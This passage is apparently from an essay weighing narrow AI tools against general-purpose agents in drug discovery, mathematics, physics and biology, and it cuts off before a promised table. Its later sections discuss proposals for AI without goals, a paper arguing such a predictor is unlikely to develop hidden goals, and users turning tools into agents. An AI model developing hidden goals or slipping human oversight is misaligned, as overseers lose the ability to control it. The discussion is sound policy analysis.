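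Adding more tests does not always help. In one of their examples, a single test with a correlation of 0.9 finds one good drug for every 14 candidates screened. Three tests in a row, each with a correlation of 0.6, need 70 candidates to find one and still let through a larger share of failures. A second test can even make decisions worse if it mostly repeats the first and poorly predicts results in patients. Two programs that both score how well a molecule fits a protein could easily have this problem.

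If the model is right, tools that generate more candidates will help mainly where a good test already exists. A dish of bacteria is a fairly good test of whether a molecule kills them, so searching millions of possible antibiotics makes sense. Animals are poor models of ALS, so a longer list of molecules for that disease mostly leads to more failures.

AI could do better than this in two ways. It could improve the test, for example by finding patterns in human tissue that predict a patient's response, or it could improve the pool of candidates, which Scannell and Bosley hold fixed. If a generative model raised the share of workable candidates from 1% to 2%, the chance of success in the 14% case would rise to about 22%, slightly higher than if ten times as many candidates were screened.

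The model is more convincing as a guide to decisions than as an account of the past. Scannell and Bosley suggest that good tests lead to cures and are then no longer needed, which leaves researchers with the diseases that have bad tests. This is plausible, but nobody can measure the correlations precisely, since few candidates reach patients. Century of Bio's *AI Versus Eroom's Law* instead endorses Teslo's view that the cost of clinical development is the main cause. The two explanations are partly compatible, because failed drugs account for most of the cost of development.

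### Economists' models of research

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) models research as a set of tasks that all have to get done. The results depend mainly on how far the model assumes good work on one task can make up for poor work on another. Suppose two equally important tasks both start with an output of 1, and a machine makes one of them a million times more productive. Total output rises to about 500,000 if it is calculated as an ordinary average, but only to about 2 if it is calculated as a harmonic mean, the kind of average behind Amdahl's law.

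Jones mostly uses the harmonic mean. Equipment, buildings and materials take about a third of research spending. If machines became infinitely productive at the tasks this spending covers, progress would be 2.25 times as fast. Amdahl's law alone would give a 1.5-fold speedup, and laboratories could multiply that by another 1.5 by moving the money they save to the remaining tasks. If AI could take on only half of those machine tasks, because the rest need microscopes or particle accelerators, progress would be only 44% faster.

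By the same reasoning, the range of tasks a machine can do matters more than how well it does each one. To make progress ten times as fast, machines would have to take over about half of the research tasks that people do now, no matter how good the machines were. This limits how much narrow tools can speed up research. Jones gives the example of AlphaFold, which radically improves a few tasks but does not speed up drug design very much.

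The evidence for the harmonic mean is indirect. It comes from a study of how research teams' output varies with who is on them, which may be a poor guide to what happens when machines improve. Jones also points out that computers have sped up statistical calculations enormously without a comparable acceleration in economics, which suggests strong bottlenecks, at least in that field.

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Charles Jones and Tonetti, 2026) applies similar reasoning, known as "weak links", to the whole economy. In its model, automation raises output by only about 4% after 20 years. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the gap between economists' forecasts and those of AI companies to the weak-links assumption. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), on the blog Bayesian Investor, forecasts much faster growth than even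 Jones's fastest scenario because it predicts earlier automation, and a weak link limits growth only until it is automated.

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in a book chapter also called *AI in Science*, present a model that is more favorable to tools. They divide research into four stages: posing a question, forming an idea, designing candidates and testing them. AI's main role is to predict where to search. Suppose exactly one of a million molecules binds to a protein. Finding it by testing molecules at random would take about 500,000 tests on average, but with an AI model whose suggestions each have a 1% chance of being right, it would take about 100.

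Agrawal and colleagues multiply the productivity of the four stages together, so a design tool that is ten times better makes each scientist ten times as productive. This is far more than Amdahl's law would allow, because they measure output per scientist rather than the time taken to get a result, and they treat every test as decisive. That second assumption is reasonable for testing whether a molecule binds, but not for testing whether it helps patients. They expect that experiments and trials may hold back overall productivity for a long time, and they assume that human judgement will remain essential where data are sparse. They also cite a study by Cavalli in which specialist laboratories hired more biologists after AlphaFold's release to check and interpret its predictions. If that is right, AlphaFold moved the bottleneck to that next step.

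### Four bottlenecks

Physical work is the most visible bottleneck, since somebody has to make a predicted molecule or crystal and measure it. *The (R)evolution of Scientific Workflows in the Agentic AI Era* (2025) suggests that automated laboratories could speed up discovery 100-fold by removing the wait for people to analyse results and plan the next experiment. By Amdahl's law, a 100-fold speedup is possible only if those waits take up at least 99% of the time, which seems unlikely in most fields because cells still have to grow and furnaces have to heat. Running many experiments at once helps less when each one depends on the result of the last. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) adds that researchers have found automated laboratories hard to troubleshoot remotely and too inflexible for exploratory work. Automation can therefore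 ease this bottleneck considerably for routine measurements, but much less for other physical work.

A shortage of training data is often easier to fix because money can buy more, as it did for the Protein Data Bank. Publishing failed experiments would be cheaper still. Money helps less when each example is hard to produce. Smit and Garcia (2026), in *The data-only illusion in materials discovery*, argue that AI in materials science also needs deep chemical knowledge because data is scarce and synthesis is difficult. Data on how patients respond to new drugs can grow only as fast as the trials that produce it. OpenAI seems to recognise both problems, as it has called for wider access to medical data and for investment in laboratories, according to Axios' *OpenAI lobbies for expanded AI role in life sciences* (2026).

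Outcomes that take years to appear in patients are the hardest to speed up, since five-year survival takes five years to observe. Surrogate outcomes shorten the wait, but a surrogate is also a test in Scannell and Bosley's sense, so its usefulness depends on how well it correlates with what happens to patients. Establishing that correlation requires long trials of earlier drugs. Experts consulted for Sertkaya and Berger's report expected wider use of surrogates to cut the cost of developing a drug by about 13%, one of the smaller savings they considered.

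However, much of a trial's length, such as the time spent enrolling patients, does not depend on biology. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests that AI could search health records for people who qualify, a task suited to a narrow tool. Cutting enrolment from 16 months to eight in one trial would save about a quarter as much time as making discovery instantaneous, and a drug usually needs several trials.

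Adoption and regulation are the bottleneck people have the most power to change. The same experts expected the largest saving, 27%, from a more efficient FDA review process and better communication with the agency. They expected about 23% from adaptive trials, which change course as results come in, and 22% from simpler trial plans. They thought adaptive trials would help mainly by raising the odds of success, and hardly at all by saving time. These figures are all opinions, and the savings probably overlap.

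Some of the delay in drug development is deliberate. The pharmacologist David Siderovski told Fortune, in *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025), that the process is slow so that companies can establish safety and efficacy. Most AI imaging devices skip trials, so there is little evidence on whether they help patients live longer. Reforms that make trials faster or cheaper would still produce such evidence.

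### Where a narrow tool should do well

Kohli's three reasons why protein folding suited AI (many possible answers, a clear measure of success and plentiful data) describe where a prediction is likely to succeed. The models above suggest slightly different conditions for a narrow tool's predictions to lead to benefits: abundant clean data, a cheap check that researchers can trust, and a short path from a confirmed answer to its use.

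The check is probably the most important of the three, because plentiful data can't make up for a check that measures the wrong thing. When data is missing, a program with a reliable check can generate its own examples and learn from them, as AlphaTensor did.

The fields covered so far fit these conditions fairly well, but this is a weak test because anyone who knows the record could choose conditions to match it.

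- Protein structure prediction has a large archive and a trusted check, and it succeeded at prediction, but the path from a structure to a treatment is long.
- Protein design draws on the same archive and has a quick laboratory test for binding, which explains its rapid progress up to that point and the lack of evidence beyond it.
- Weather forecasting meets all three conditions, with decades of consistent data, a check every day and forecasters who can use the output within hours, and it has the best record of everyday use.
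- Algorithm search needs little outside data and has an almost perfect check, and engineers can install better code immediately, while a new result in pure mathematics may have no use at all.
- Materials discovery has plenty of calculated data but few measurements, and its cheap check, the calculated energy, is a poor guide to what chemists can make.
- Drug discovery has good data and cheap tests for binding, but the check that matters takes years, so the clearest gains are in the steps before patients take the drug.
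- Medical imaging has large archives of scans and a short path into hospitals, but the usual check is whether the software finds disease, not whether patients are better off.

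## What general-purpose models and agents have added

In 2026 general-purpose models and agents solved mathematical problems far harder than any that AlphaTensor, FunSearch or AlphaEvolve had solved. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a LessWrong post from early December (djbinder, 2026), counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months. That is more than in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the most resolved in any single year before 2026 was four.

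djbinder ranked the problems by how often papers mention them. This simple rule leaves little room for choosing problems to suit the result, but it measures fame rather than difficulty or importance. AI companies also tend to try famous problems first, so obscure ones may be falling more slowly. The count also doesn't measure how much of the work AI did on each problem.

A different ranking gives a similar result. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems by having language models compare pairs and pick the more important problem. On 6 October OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. These include apparent proofs for 90 of the 500, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026).

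### How often the models succeed

When OpenAI published ten results in August, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that it hadn't said how many attempts had failed. The October release is more informative. The model tried about 4,000 problems and made progress on 372, or about 9%. Of those 372, OpenAI says the model fully solved 63% (about 6% of all the problems it tried) and solved special cases of another 27%. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result.

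About 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. This check doesn't establish that the Lean statement matches the original problem, and nobody had yet confirmed that the statements matched when Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

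OpenAI says a single agent produced almost every one of its 372 math results from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). If so, most of them count as the work of general agents rather than people using a model as a tool. Outsiders can't check this because OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the proofs.

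### What people contributed to four famous results

The best-known results of the year involved more human help, in very different forms.

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Four points at the corners of a unit square have four such pairs, while four points that form two equilateral triangles have five. Erdős thought that for large *n* the number of pairs could grow only barely faster than *n*. In May an OpenAI model disproved this with arrangements in which the number grows like *n* to the power 1 + ε, for some small fixed ε. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that ε can be more than 0.014, according to *AI solves an 80 year old Erdos problem*, a column from the Mathematical Association of America.

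The column attributes the model's success to assuming that Erdős was wrong and persistently applying known methods until it found a counterexample. Outside mathematicians also wrote a companion paper at OpenAI's request. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, several experts said that a proof of Erdős's conjecture would have been mathematically much richer than a counterexample. But researchers adapted the method a week later to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*.

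The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wondered whether a smooth flow under these equations can "blow up", or reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 agents proved that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The agents took 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

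OpenAI's staff steered this work throughout. They chose the problem and asked some groups of agents to prove that blow-up is impossible and others to prove that it happens. After nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the staff moved more agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. Later the staff used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to collect the best ideas from each group and share them with the others.

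Scientific American credits the idea of using an outside force to the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Most experts leave the force out of the equations because they assume it makes no difference. Tristan Buckmaster, of New York University, and Levent Alpöge, of Anthropic, had worked on this approach for about a year with the help of Anthropic's models. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports Buckmaster's complaint that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of the pair's unpublished work. OpenAI denies seeing any of that work, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

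The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A partial result in one of OpenAI's October papers implies that the number of primes below *x* differs from the predicted number by at most roughly *x* to the power 7/8. The full hypothesis lowers that power to 1/2, which for *x* = 10¹⁶ reduces the possible error from about 100 trillion to about 100 million. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis, found with Anthropic's Claude. He says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read, and the Lean community certified it the next day. A 76,000-line version followed within a week.

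Three days after Alpöge's announcement, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new algorithm for finding minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects a network, such as cables joining every town in a region. The algorithm's running time grows only in proportion to the number of possible links, and it makes no random choices. Earlier methods either used random choices or were very slightly slower, so this settles an old theoretical question but probably won't save much time in practice. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), quotes the three researchers as writing that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically GPT-6.2 Astra. Their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify the result.

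In three of these four cases, people shaped the work before or during the search, or improved the result afterwards. In the spanning tree paper, the model came closest to doing the creative part alone, but people still had to pose the question and understand the answer.

### Comparison with the search programs

AlphaEvolve made slight improvements on 23 of 67 problems, a higher success rate than OpenAI's 9%, but its problems were much easier. The general-purpose models also did much more than find examples. Only 21% of OpenAI's 372 results are counterexamples, and most of the rest prove or disprove a general statement. djbinder likewise found that counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

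This difference follows from how the systems work. Search programs need a score for partial progress, and there is no obvious way to score half a proof. A general-purpose model can set its own intermediate goals, abandon an approach and borrow a method from another field, so only the finished proof needs to be checked. It can also write the Lean version itself. It can therefore solve a much wider range of problems, provided somebody can tell a correct answer from a wrong one.

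The search programs are ahead on practical use, since companies already run code that AlphaDev and AlphaEvolve found. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical implications of the October results. One of them speeds up the Fourier transform, a basic operation in signal processing, but by far too little to matter on any real computer. He still expects some of the ideas to have practical uses once mathematicians understand them. That seems likely given the history of mathematics, but it could take decades.

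### Theoretical physics

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and experts in neighbouring specialities considerably longer. One problem is to calculate a quantity related to black holes in four dimensions. To solve it, an agent has to find a paper with a similar calculation in five dimensions, adapt the equations, and write a program to solve them.

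With web access, GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 final answers right without hints, at an average cost of under $3 per problem. Several of its answers were initially marked wrong because of errors in the human solutions. Without web access, it and Claude Opus 5.5 each got 92% right, so the models seem to have memorised much of the relevant literature.

Some of the specialists had used AI to help solve their problems, so a few answers may have leaked to the models. The choice of problems is a bigger limitation. Chandra and colleagues told contributors to publish important results rather than submit them, and they describe the submitted problems as "turn-the-crank" research, in which known techniques extend an existing result. They also write that autonomous agents had not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics, because a calculation with a definite answer comes late in a project,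 after somebody has built a theory and decided what to calculate with it.

The physicist John Sous (2026) similarly argues in *Is Physics Dead?* that the hardest part of physics is usually finding a simplification that discards almost everything about a problem except what matters. Sous adds that models still drift during long projects, make inconsistent choices and fail to retain what they have already established.

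### Discoveries in biology

In September Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. As of early October, nobody knew what the new system does. Researchers can find genes that resemble known ones by searching a database, but they need laboratory experiments to find out what those genes do. CRISPR-like systems could be very valuable for gene editing, though most enzymes never become tools.

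Credit for the discovery is also disputed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that Mestre did not allege deliberate copying but suspected that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic says that it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't read them. Even if Anthropic is right on every point, the agents' contribution may be small, because the Copenhagen team would presumably have published the finding anyway.

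Laboratory-confirmed discoveries that agents made in 2026 are hard to count because biology has no list of famous problems that are clearly either solved or open. *The Virtual Lab of AI agents designs new SARS-CoV-2 nanobodies* (Swanson, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier case, in which a team of language-model agents planned the design of nanobodies, small antibody fragments, against new variants of the coronavirus. The agents chose to use a physics-based program, a protein language model and AlphaFold. Of the 92 designs that people then made and tested, two bound better to recent variants. The agents replaced some of the scientists' planning, but narrow tools made the predictions and laboratory tests provided the confirmation.

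No drug that the agents of 2026 designed could have finished its clinical trials yet.

### Ordinary research work

Unlike most work, mathematics and physics calculations have definite answers. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI. Staff graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of an employee, and no model met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 82% on average and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models analysed a data centre at the level of a contractor.

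On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious weakness in an agent that has to judge its own progress.

This test is small, and an earlier round in October used only 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch's graders may also favour their own group's way of doing things. The gap may not last long, though. The leaders in the October round scored 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*), so if the two rounds are comparable, the best score rose by 17 points in about a month.

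People working with a model can do better than the model alone. For *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours to speed up a program that trains AI models. Those with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. The study was a pilot on a single, automatically scored programming task. It compared two general-purpose models with each other, so the total benefit of using AI could be much larger.

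### Where the advantage appears

These results broadly fit the idea that general-purpose models have their largest advantage where someone can reliably check the answer. The models did extremely well on proofs and on calculations with a known result, and less well on Epoch's tasks, where quality is a matter of judgement. Part of this pattern could be an artefact, since success is easier to demonstrate on tasks that are easy to grade. Hong and colleagues give another reason for doubt, which is that developers sometimes train models for the benchmarks themselves.

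People can also do the checking, as in the spanning tree paper, where the three researchers verified their result themselves. But computer checking becomes more important as output grows, because few mathematicians have time to read hundreds of new papers, let alone 17 million lines of Lean.

Agents seem to depend more on narrow tools as problems become more physical. In mathematics they mainly used ordinary non-AI software, including Lean, whereas the agents that designed nanobodies relied on AlphaFold. A specialised model can predict a protein's shape in minutes, so it would make little sense for an agent to work it out by reasoning in words. The table compares the best results in each field.

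| Field | Narrow tools | General-purpose models and agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | Slightly better constructions | Proofs of famous conjectures |
| Algorithms | Small improvements, some in wide use | Major theoretical advances |
| Protein structure | Correct overall shapes for most single proteins | Reasonable predictions with access to databases |
| Biology in the laboratory | Many designed proteins that bind their targets | A few nanobodies, designed with narrow tools; an enzyme system of unknown function |
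| Medicine | A repurposed drug that reduced COVID-19 deaths; a psoriasis drug under review | Too early for trial results |

### Later dates, larger budgets and less time

The comparison is unfair in both directions. In mathematics, it compares programs from 2022 to 2025 with models from late 2026. A specialised program built today with the same money and newer methods would presumably do better than AlphaTensor did, but the leading companies now put most of their effort into general-purpose models. The gap is even wider if AlphaEvolve isn't counted as a narrow tool.

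Spending explains some of the gap. The Navier–Stokes search cost millions of dollars, far more than a typical AlphaEvolve run. But most of OpenAI's October results were also cheap to produce, and many of them are on harder problems than anything AlphaEvolve solved. These costs exclude training the model, which its developer can spread over millions of other uses, while the cost of training a narrow tool has to be justified by a single task.

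In medicine, the narrow tools have had more time to produce results, since their two clearest successes date from 2020. It would be fairer to compare the two kinds of system at the same age. A year after AlphaFold2's success at CASP14, nobody could point to a patient it had helped either. At the average pace Sertkaya and Berger report, a drug project that an agent started in September 2026 would reach the market in mid-2036.

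## What the record implies for a future with tools only

Most proposals to rely on AI tools would allow far more than narrow systems like AlphaFold and weather models. Some would allow general-purpose models that answer questions, and some would allow agents with limited tasks. The achievements of narrow tools are therefore roughly the least that these proposals could deliver.

### The case for relying on tools

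Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* proposes prohibiting only AI that is highly autonomous, general and capable all at once. People could still build general "oracles" that answer questions, and could combine several systems under human oversight. He argues that science already has plenty of talented people, so it mainly needs to give them better tools. He considers slower cures a real loss but thinks it is worth accepting, because people can still build more powerful systems later if someone shows how to do it safely.

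Aguirre points out that AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4, so even a strict limit on computing power would still allow many similar tools. But that comparison is little help in predicting how much they would achieve.

The physicist Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, campaigns against artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as people. In a 2024 speech he called it "unnecessary, undesirable and preventable", according to Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024). Tegmark's essay *The Hopium Wars* cites the Nobel Prize for AlphaFold as a sign of what tools can do for medicine. It argues that AGI would currently add little to what tools will be able to deliver, and that a beneficial version would be worth waiting another couple of decades for.

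The prize rewarded the prediction and design of proteins, which is still several stages away from helping patients. Tegmark also defines a tool very broadly, as AI that people can control and that helps them accomplish specific goals. An agent that reliably followed instructions would qualify, so the claim that tools can do nearly everything is partly true by definition. The mathematical results of 2026 count against him only if people were not really in control of the agents.

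The engineer K. Eric Drexler has given the most detailed account of how tools could replace general agents. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes advanced AI as a large collection of services, each of which does a limited task such as translating a text or designing a part. No single task needs every skill, so no single system has to have them all. Developing a new service is also a series of limited tasks, which other services can help with. Drexler concludes that general agents offer "no compelling value". His later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* applies this approach to large projects. Several models propose competing plans and criticise one another's, people choose a plan, and specialised systems carry out the parts.

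Protein design already works somewhat as it would in a future with tools only, since RFdiffusion, ProteinMPNN and AlphaFold2 each do one step and people test the results. The main difficulty is that somebody has to anticipate every step. The A-Lab, for example, failed to make two compounds because it could not regrind and reheat a sample.

Drexler could reply that the services would include creating any missing service. But he also counts agents with limited tasks as services, and writes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes search, in which staff divided thousands of agents into competing groups, fits his description about as well as protein design does. His argument gives good reason to think that people can divide research among many systems, but not to think that each system can be narrow.

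### The case that tools will lag behind

The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will be more intelligent than tools, and also faster because nobody has to approve each step. If a human supervisor takes up half the time of each trading decision, improving the trading program can at most double the speed. People can also introduce errors. In chess played by teams of humans and computers working together, people at first chose most of the moves, but from about 2007 teams increasingly lost because of human mistakes.

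How much this delay matters depends on how long everything else takes. The agents in the Navier–Stokes search exchanged 2.7 million messages in 88 hours. A person who spent ten seconds approving each message would need 7,500 hours, or nearly four years of full-time work. A drug project takes almost ten years on average, so a committee that spends a month on each of five decisions adds only about 4%. So Branwen's argument about speed is strong for mathematics but weak for most of medicine.

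Branwen argues that agents should be more intelligent than tools because they can choose what to learn from. For example, a medical trial that adapts to early results can often stop sooner than one with a fixed size, and a good adaptive design can be at least 50% more efficient than one that gives every treatment the same number of patients. He adds that an agent can always choose only to answer questions, so the best agent can do anything the best tool can. He acknowledges that this assumes the agent has had enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful. The argument also compares ideal systems, whereas the real agents that designed nanobodies relied on a tool, AlphaFold.

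A tool can choose what to learn from without being a general agent. GNoME improved by training on calculations for the crystals it had picked, and the A-Lab's software learned from failed recipes. Branwen's point is a good objection to a rule that allows only fixed predictors, but narrow tools can also learn by trial and error.

The economic argument for general agents is harder to answer. Guy Raveh, a commenter, suggested speeding up biological tools like AlphaFold while slowing down language models. Barnett (2026) replied in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, predicting that AlphaFold would have a "much smaller effect on human health and wellbeing" than general agents that can do many different jobs. Medical progress needs factories, supply chains and clinics as well as discoveries. For example, more medical research in 1925 would not have produced MRI scanners,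 because they depended on other industries, such as large-scale helium liquefaction.

The studies of AlphaFold's effects fit the first half of this prediction, since they found more basic research but no clear increase in early drug research. There is no comparable evidence for the second half, because general agents have no record in health yet. Barnett also compares a single tool with a whole class of systems. A fairer comparison would be between general agents and all the narrow tools people could build for drug design, diagnosis, manufacturing and logistics. The MRI example also shows a limit of purely digital agents, which can plan a helium plant but still need people or robots to build it.

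Barnett estimates that delaying AI by a decade would lead to nearly a billion deaths that faster medical progress might have prevented. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 600 million in a decade, so the estimate looks too high even if AI would eventually prevent every death.

### General knowledge without goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes "Scientist AI", a system that would keep the breadth of general-purpose models but not their ability to pursue goals. One part would generate theories that could explain the data, and another would use them to estimate the probability that a statement is true. The system would not carry memories from one question to the next, and its training would never reward it for the effects of its answers on the world.

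In research, Scientist AI would start with the existing data and assign a probability to each theory. It would then propose experiments that should reduce the uncertainty about which theory is right. People would carry them out and add the results to the data for the next round.

Suppose two theories of a disease are equally likely. An experiment can't help distinguish them if both predict the same result. Another experiment has a 90% chance of a positive result if the first theory is right and a 10% chance if the second is. Whatever the result, one theory will then be nine times as likely as the other. The uncertainty falls from 1 bit, the uncertainty of a coin toss, to about 0.47 bits, so the experiment provides about 0.53 bits of information.

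There are far too many possible experiments to score them all this way. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose that the system simulate experiments by picking a theory and generating the result that theory predicts. One network would learn from these simulations to estimate how informative an experiment is, and a second would learn from those estimates to propose informative experiments more often.

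This would answer Branwen's point about learning, since the system chooses the experiments but people decide whether to run them. However, the system is still mostly a plan. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) argues mathematically that, under stated assumptions, such a system is very unlikely to develop hidden goals, but it doesn't address scientific ability. LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, expects Scientist AI to generate hypotheses in fields such as medicine, but its announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), doesn't report any discoveries. LawZero is also researching versions that act as agents.

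For now, the best evidence comes from ordinary general-purpose models. They can answer most well-defined physics questions, but Epoch AI found that they struggle to judge which findings matter. *AI is transforming science* (Manyika and Hassabis, 2026) reports that Google's AI co-scientist independently proposed hypotheses that researchers had spent years developing, about new uses for existing drugs and how bacteria become resistant to antibiotics. These predictions are impressive, but the researchers already had the hypotheses, so it is not yet known how much time the system would save a team without them.

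A system without memory would also need people or ordinary software to keep track of a long project. That would slow a proof search considerably but would hardly matter in a laboratory where each experiment takes weeks. A harder problem is keeping the system a tool. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a LessWrong post, criticises the proposal for failing to think through the consequences of success. One likely consequence is that impatient users would turn the system into an agent by feeding its answers and any new observations into the next question, a method Bengio and colleagues themselves describe.

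### How bottlenecks affect the choice

If experiments and trials limit the speed of medical progress, giving up agents slows it less. Suppose narrow tools halve the average 31 months of discovery and animal studies, while agents would eliminate them. By Sertkaya and Berger's averages, agents would shorten the path to an approved drug from about 101 months with tools alone to 86, or by 15%.

But the same bottlenecks also limit the tools, which save only about 13% of the original time in this example. This makes it hard for supporters of tools to claim both that people would lose little without agents and that tools would bring nearly all the benefits people hope for. If AI can't remove the bottlenecks, the loss is small mainly because no kind of AI delivers very much. If it can, supporters need to explain why tools could remove them about as well as agents.

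Amodei thinks AI can loosen the bottlenecks, including the speed of experiments. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he describes powerful AI as "a virtual biologist who performs all the tasks biologists do", in a passage quoted by AI for Less Suffering. Such a system would design and direct experiments as well as analyse their results. He argues that much of biology's progress comes from a small number of discoveries, often new ways to measure or change living things, and that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. Each one would make later experiments faster or more informative.

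Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* quotes Amodei as naming data, the speed of the physical world and intrinsic complexity as the main obstacles. The article agrees that his forecast would require much faster experiments and better datasets. Drexler also expects bottlenecks "will often be broken" by replacing whole processes instead of speeding up their parts, but he doesn't think this requires independent agents.

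Sceptics can point to how long medical projects take. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* discusses a cancer vaccine that technology enthusiasts credited to AI. The vaccine's phase 1 trials began in September 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and the laboratory work had started years earlier. The article also mocks the expected reply that future AI will design better experiments and simulate the ones nobody can run. But old projects can't refute that reply, because it concerns systems that didn't exist at the time.

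Agents may help most by preventing failed clinical trials. In the interview that Teslo criticises, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told Amodei that most trials fail because the drug does not work. Scannell and Bosley's model suggests that a laboratory test that identified those drugs earlier would help more than a faster way to design molecules. A narrow tool could provide such a test if it had enough examples of how laboratory results compare with results in patients. Those examples are scarce, so an agent might have an advantage if it could combine scattered evidence from biology, chemistry and old trials, but nobody has shown that one can.

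Amodei's view would gain support if agents designed a laboratory test that predicted the results of unfinished trials better than existing tests do. It would also be strong evidence if drugs developed by agents succeeded in phase 2 more often than drugs for similar targets that people had developed using narrow tools. The case for relying on tools would be stronger if agents sped up planning and analysis but still needed as many experiments, and their drugs failed as often.

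A drug company could test whether agents speed up early drug discovery without waiting years for Phase 2 results. It could randomly assign projects to teams with only narrow tools or to teams that also have agents, then count the experiments and months each team needs to reach a candidate that passes the same laboratory tests. Some groups are already connecting AI systems that plan experiments to automated laboratories. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from the research funding agency ARIA, describes the potential for a massive acceleration but calls the results so far "early shoots".

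### Why past successes may mislead

Developers of narrow tools have usually started with the fields that best suited the tools, especially those with large archives of data. Suppose only ten of 100 important scientific problems have such an archive. If tools solve eight of those ten but only nine of the other 90, someone who looked only at those ten would expect tools to solve 80% of all the problems, when they would actually solve 17%.

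The poor results for RNA suggest this is a real concern. People can build new archives, as OpenBind is trying to do for drug molecules, so the bias may not be permanent. But each archive takes money and time to build, so the next ten successes will probably come more slowly than the first ten unless data become much cheaper to collect.

The record of general agents has a similar bias. Their best results are in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof, and these results are weak evidence of how well agents would run a cancer laboratory. A fair comparison between tools and agents would correct for easy fields in both records.

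Another problem is that some narrow tools depend on general-purpose models. AlphaEvolve could not work without one, though AlphaFold2 can. The attention method AlphaFold2 uses came largely from research on machine translation, itself a narrow task. The early successes therefore don't show that narrow tools need general-purpose models, but future tools may depend on them more. Companies already make small, specialised models by training them on the outputs of larger ones, a method called distillation. Bengio and colleagues suggest using distillation to make narrow scientific tools from Scientist AI. Aguirre suggests using half of a fixed computing budget for general training and the other half for training a specific skill.

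Some tasks that look narrow may also need broad knowledge. Aguirre gives the example of self-driving cars, which must cope with almost anything that can happen on a road. A ban on general-purpose models could therefore make future narrow tools worse, even though it would have made little difference to AlphaFold2.

### Three versions of a tool-only rule

The strictest version of a tools-only future would allow only single-task systems. A looser version would add general-purpose models that answer questions but take no other action. The loosest would also allow supervised search, in which people set the problem, a general-purpose model proposes solutions, and a fixed procedure tests them and repeats the cycle. The table shows which past results each version would have allowed.

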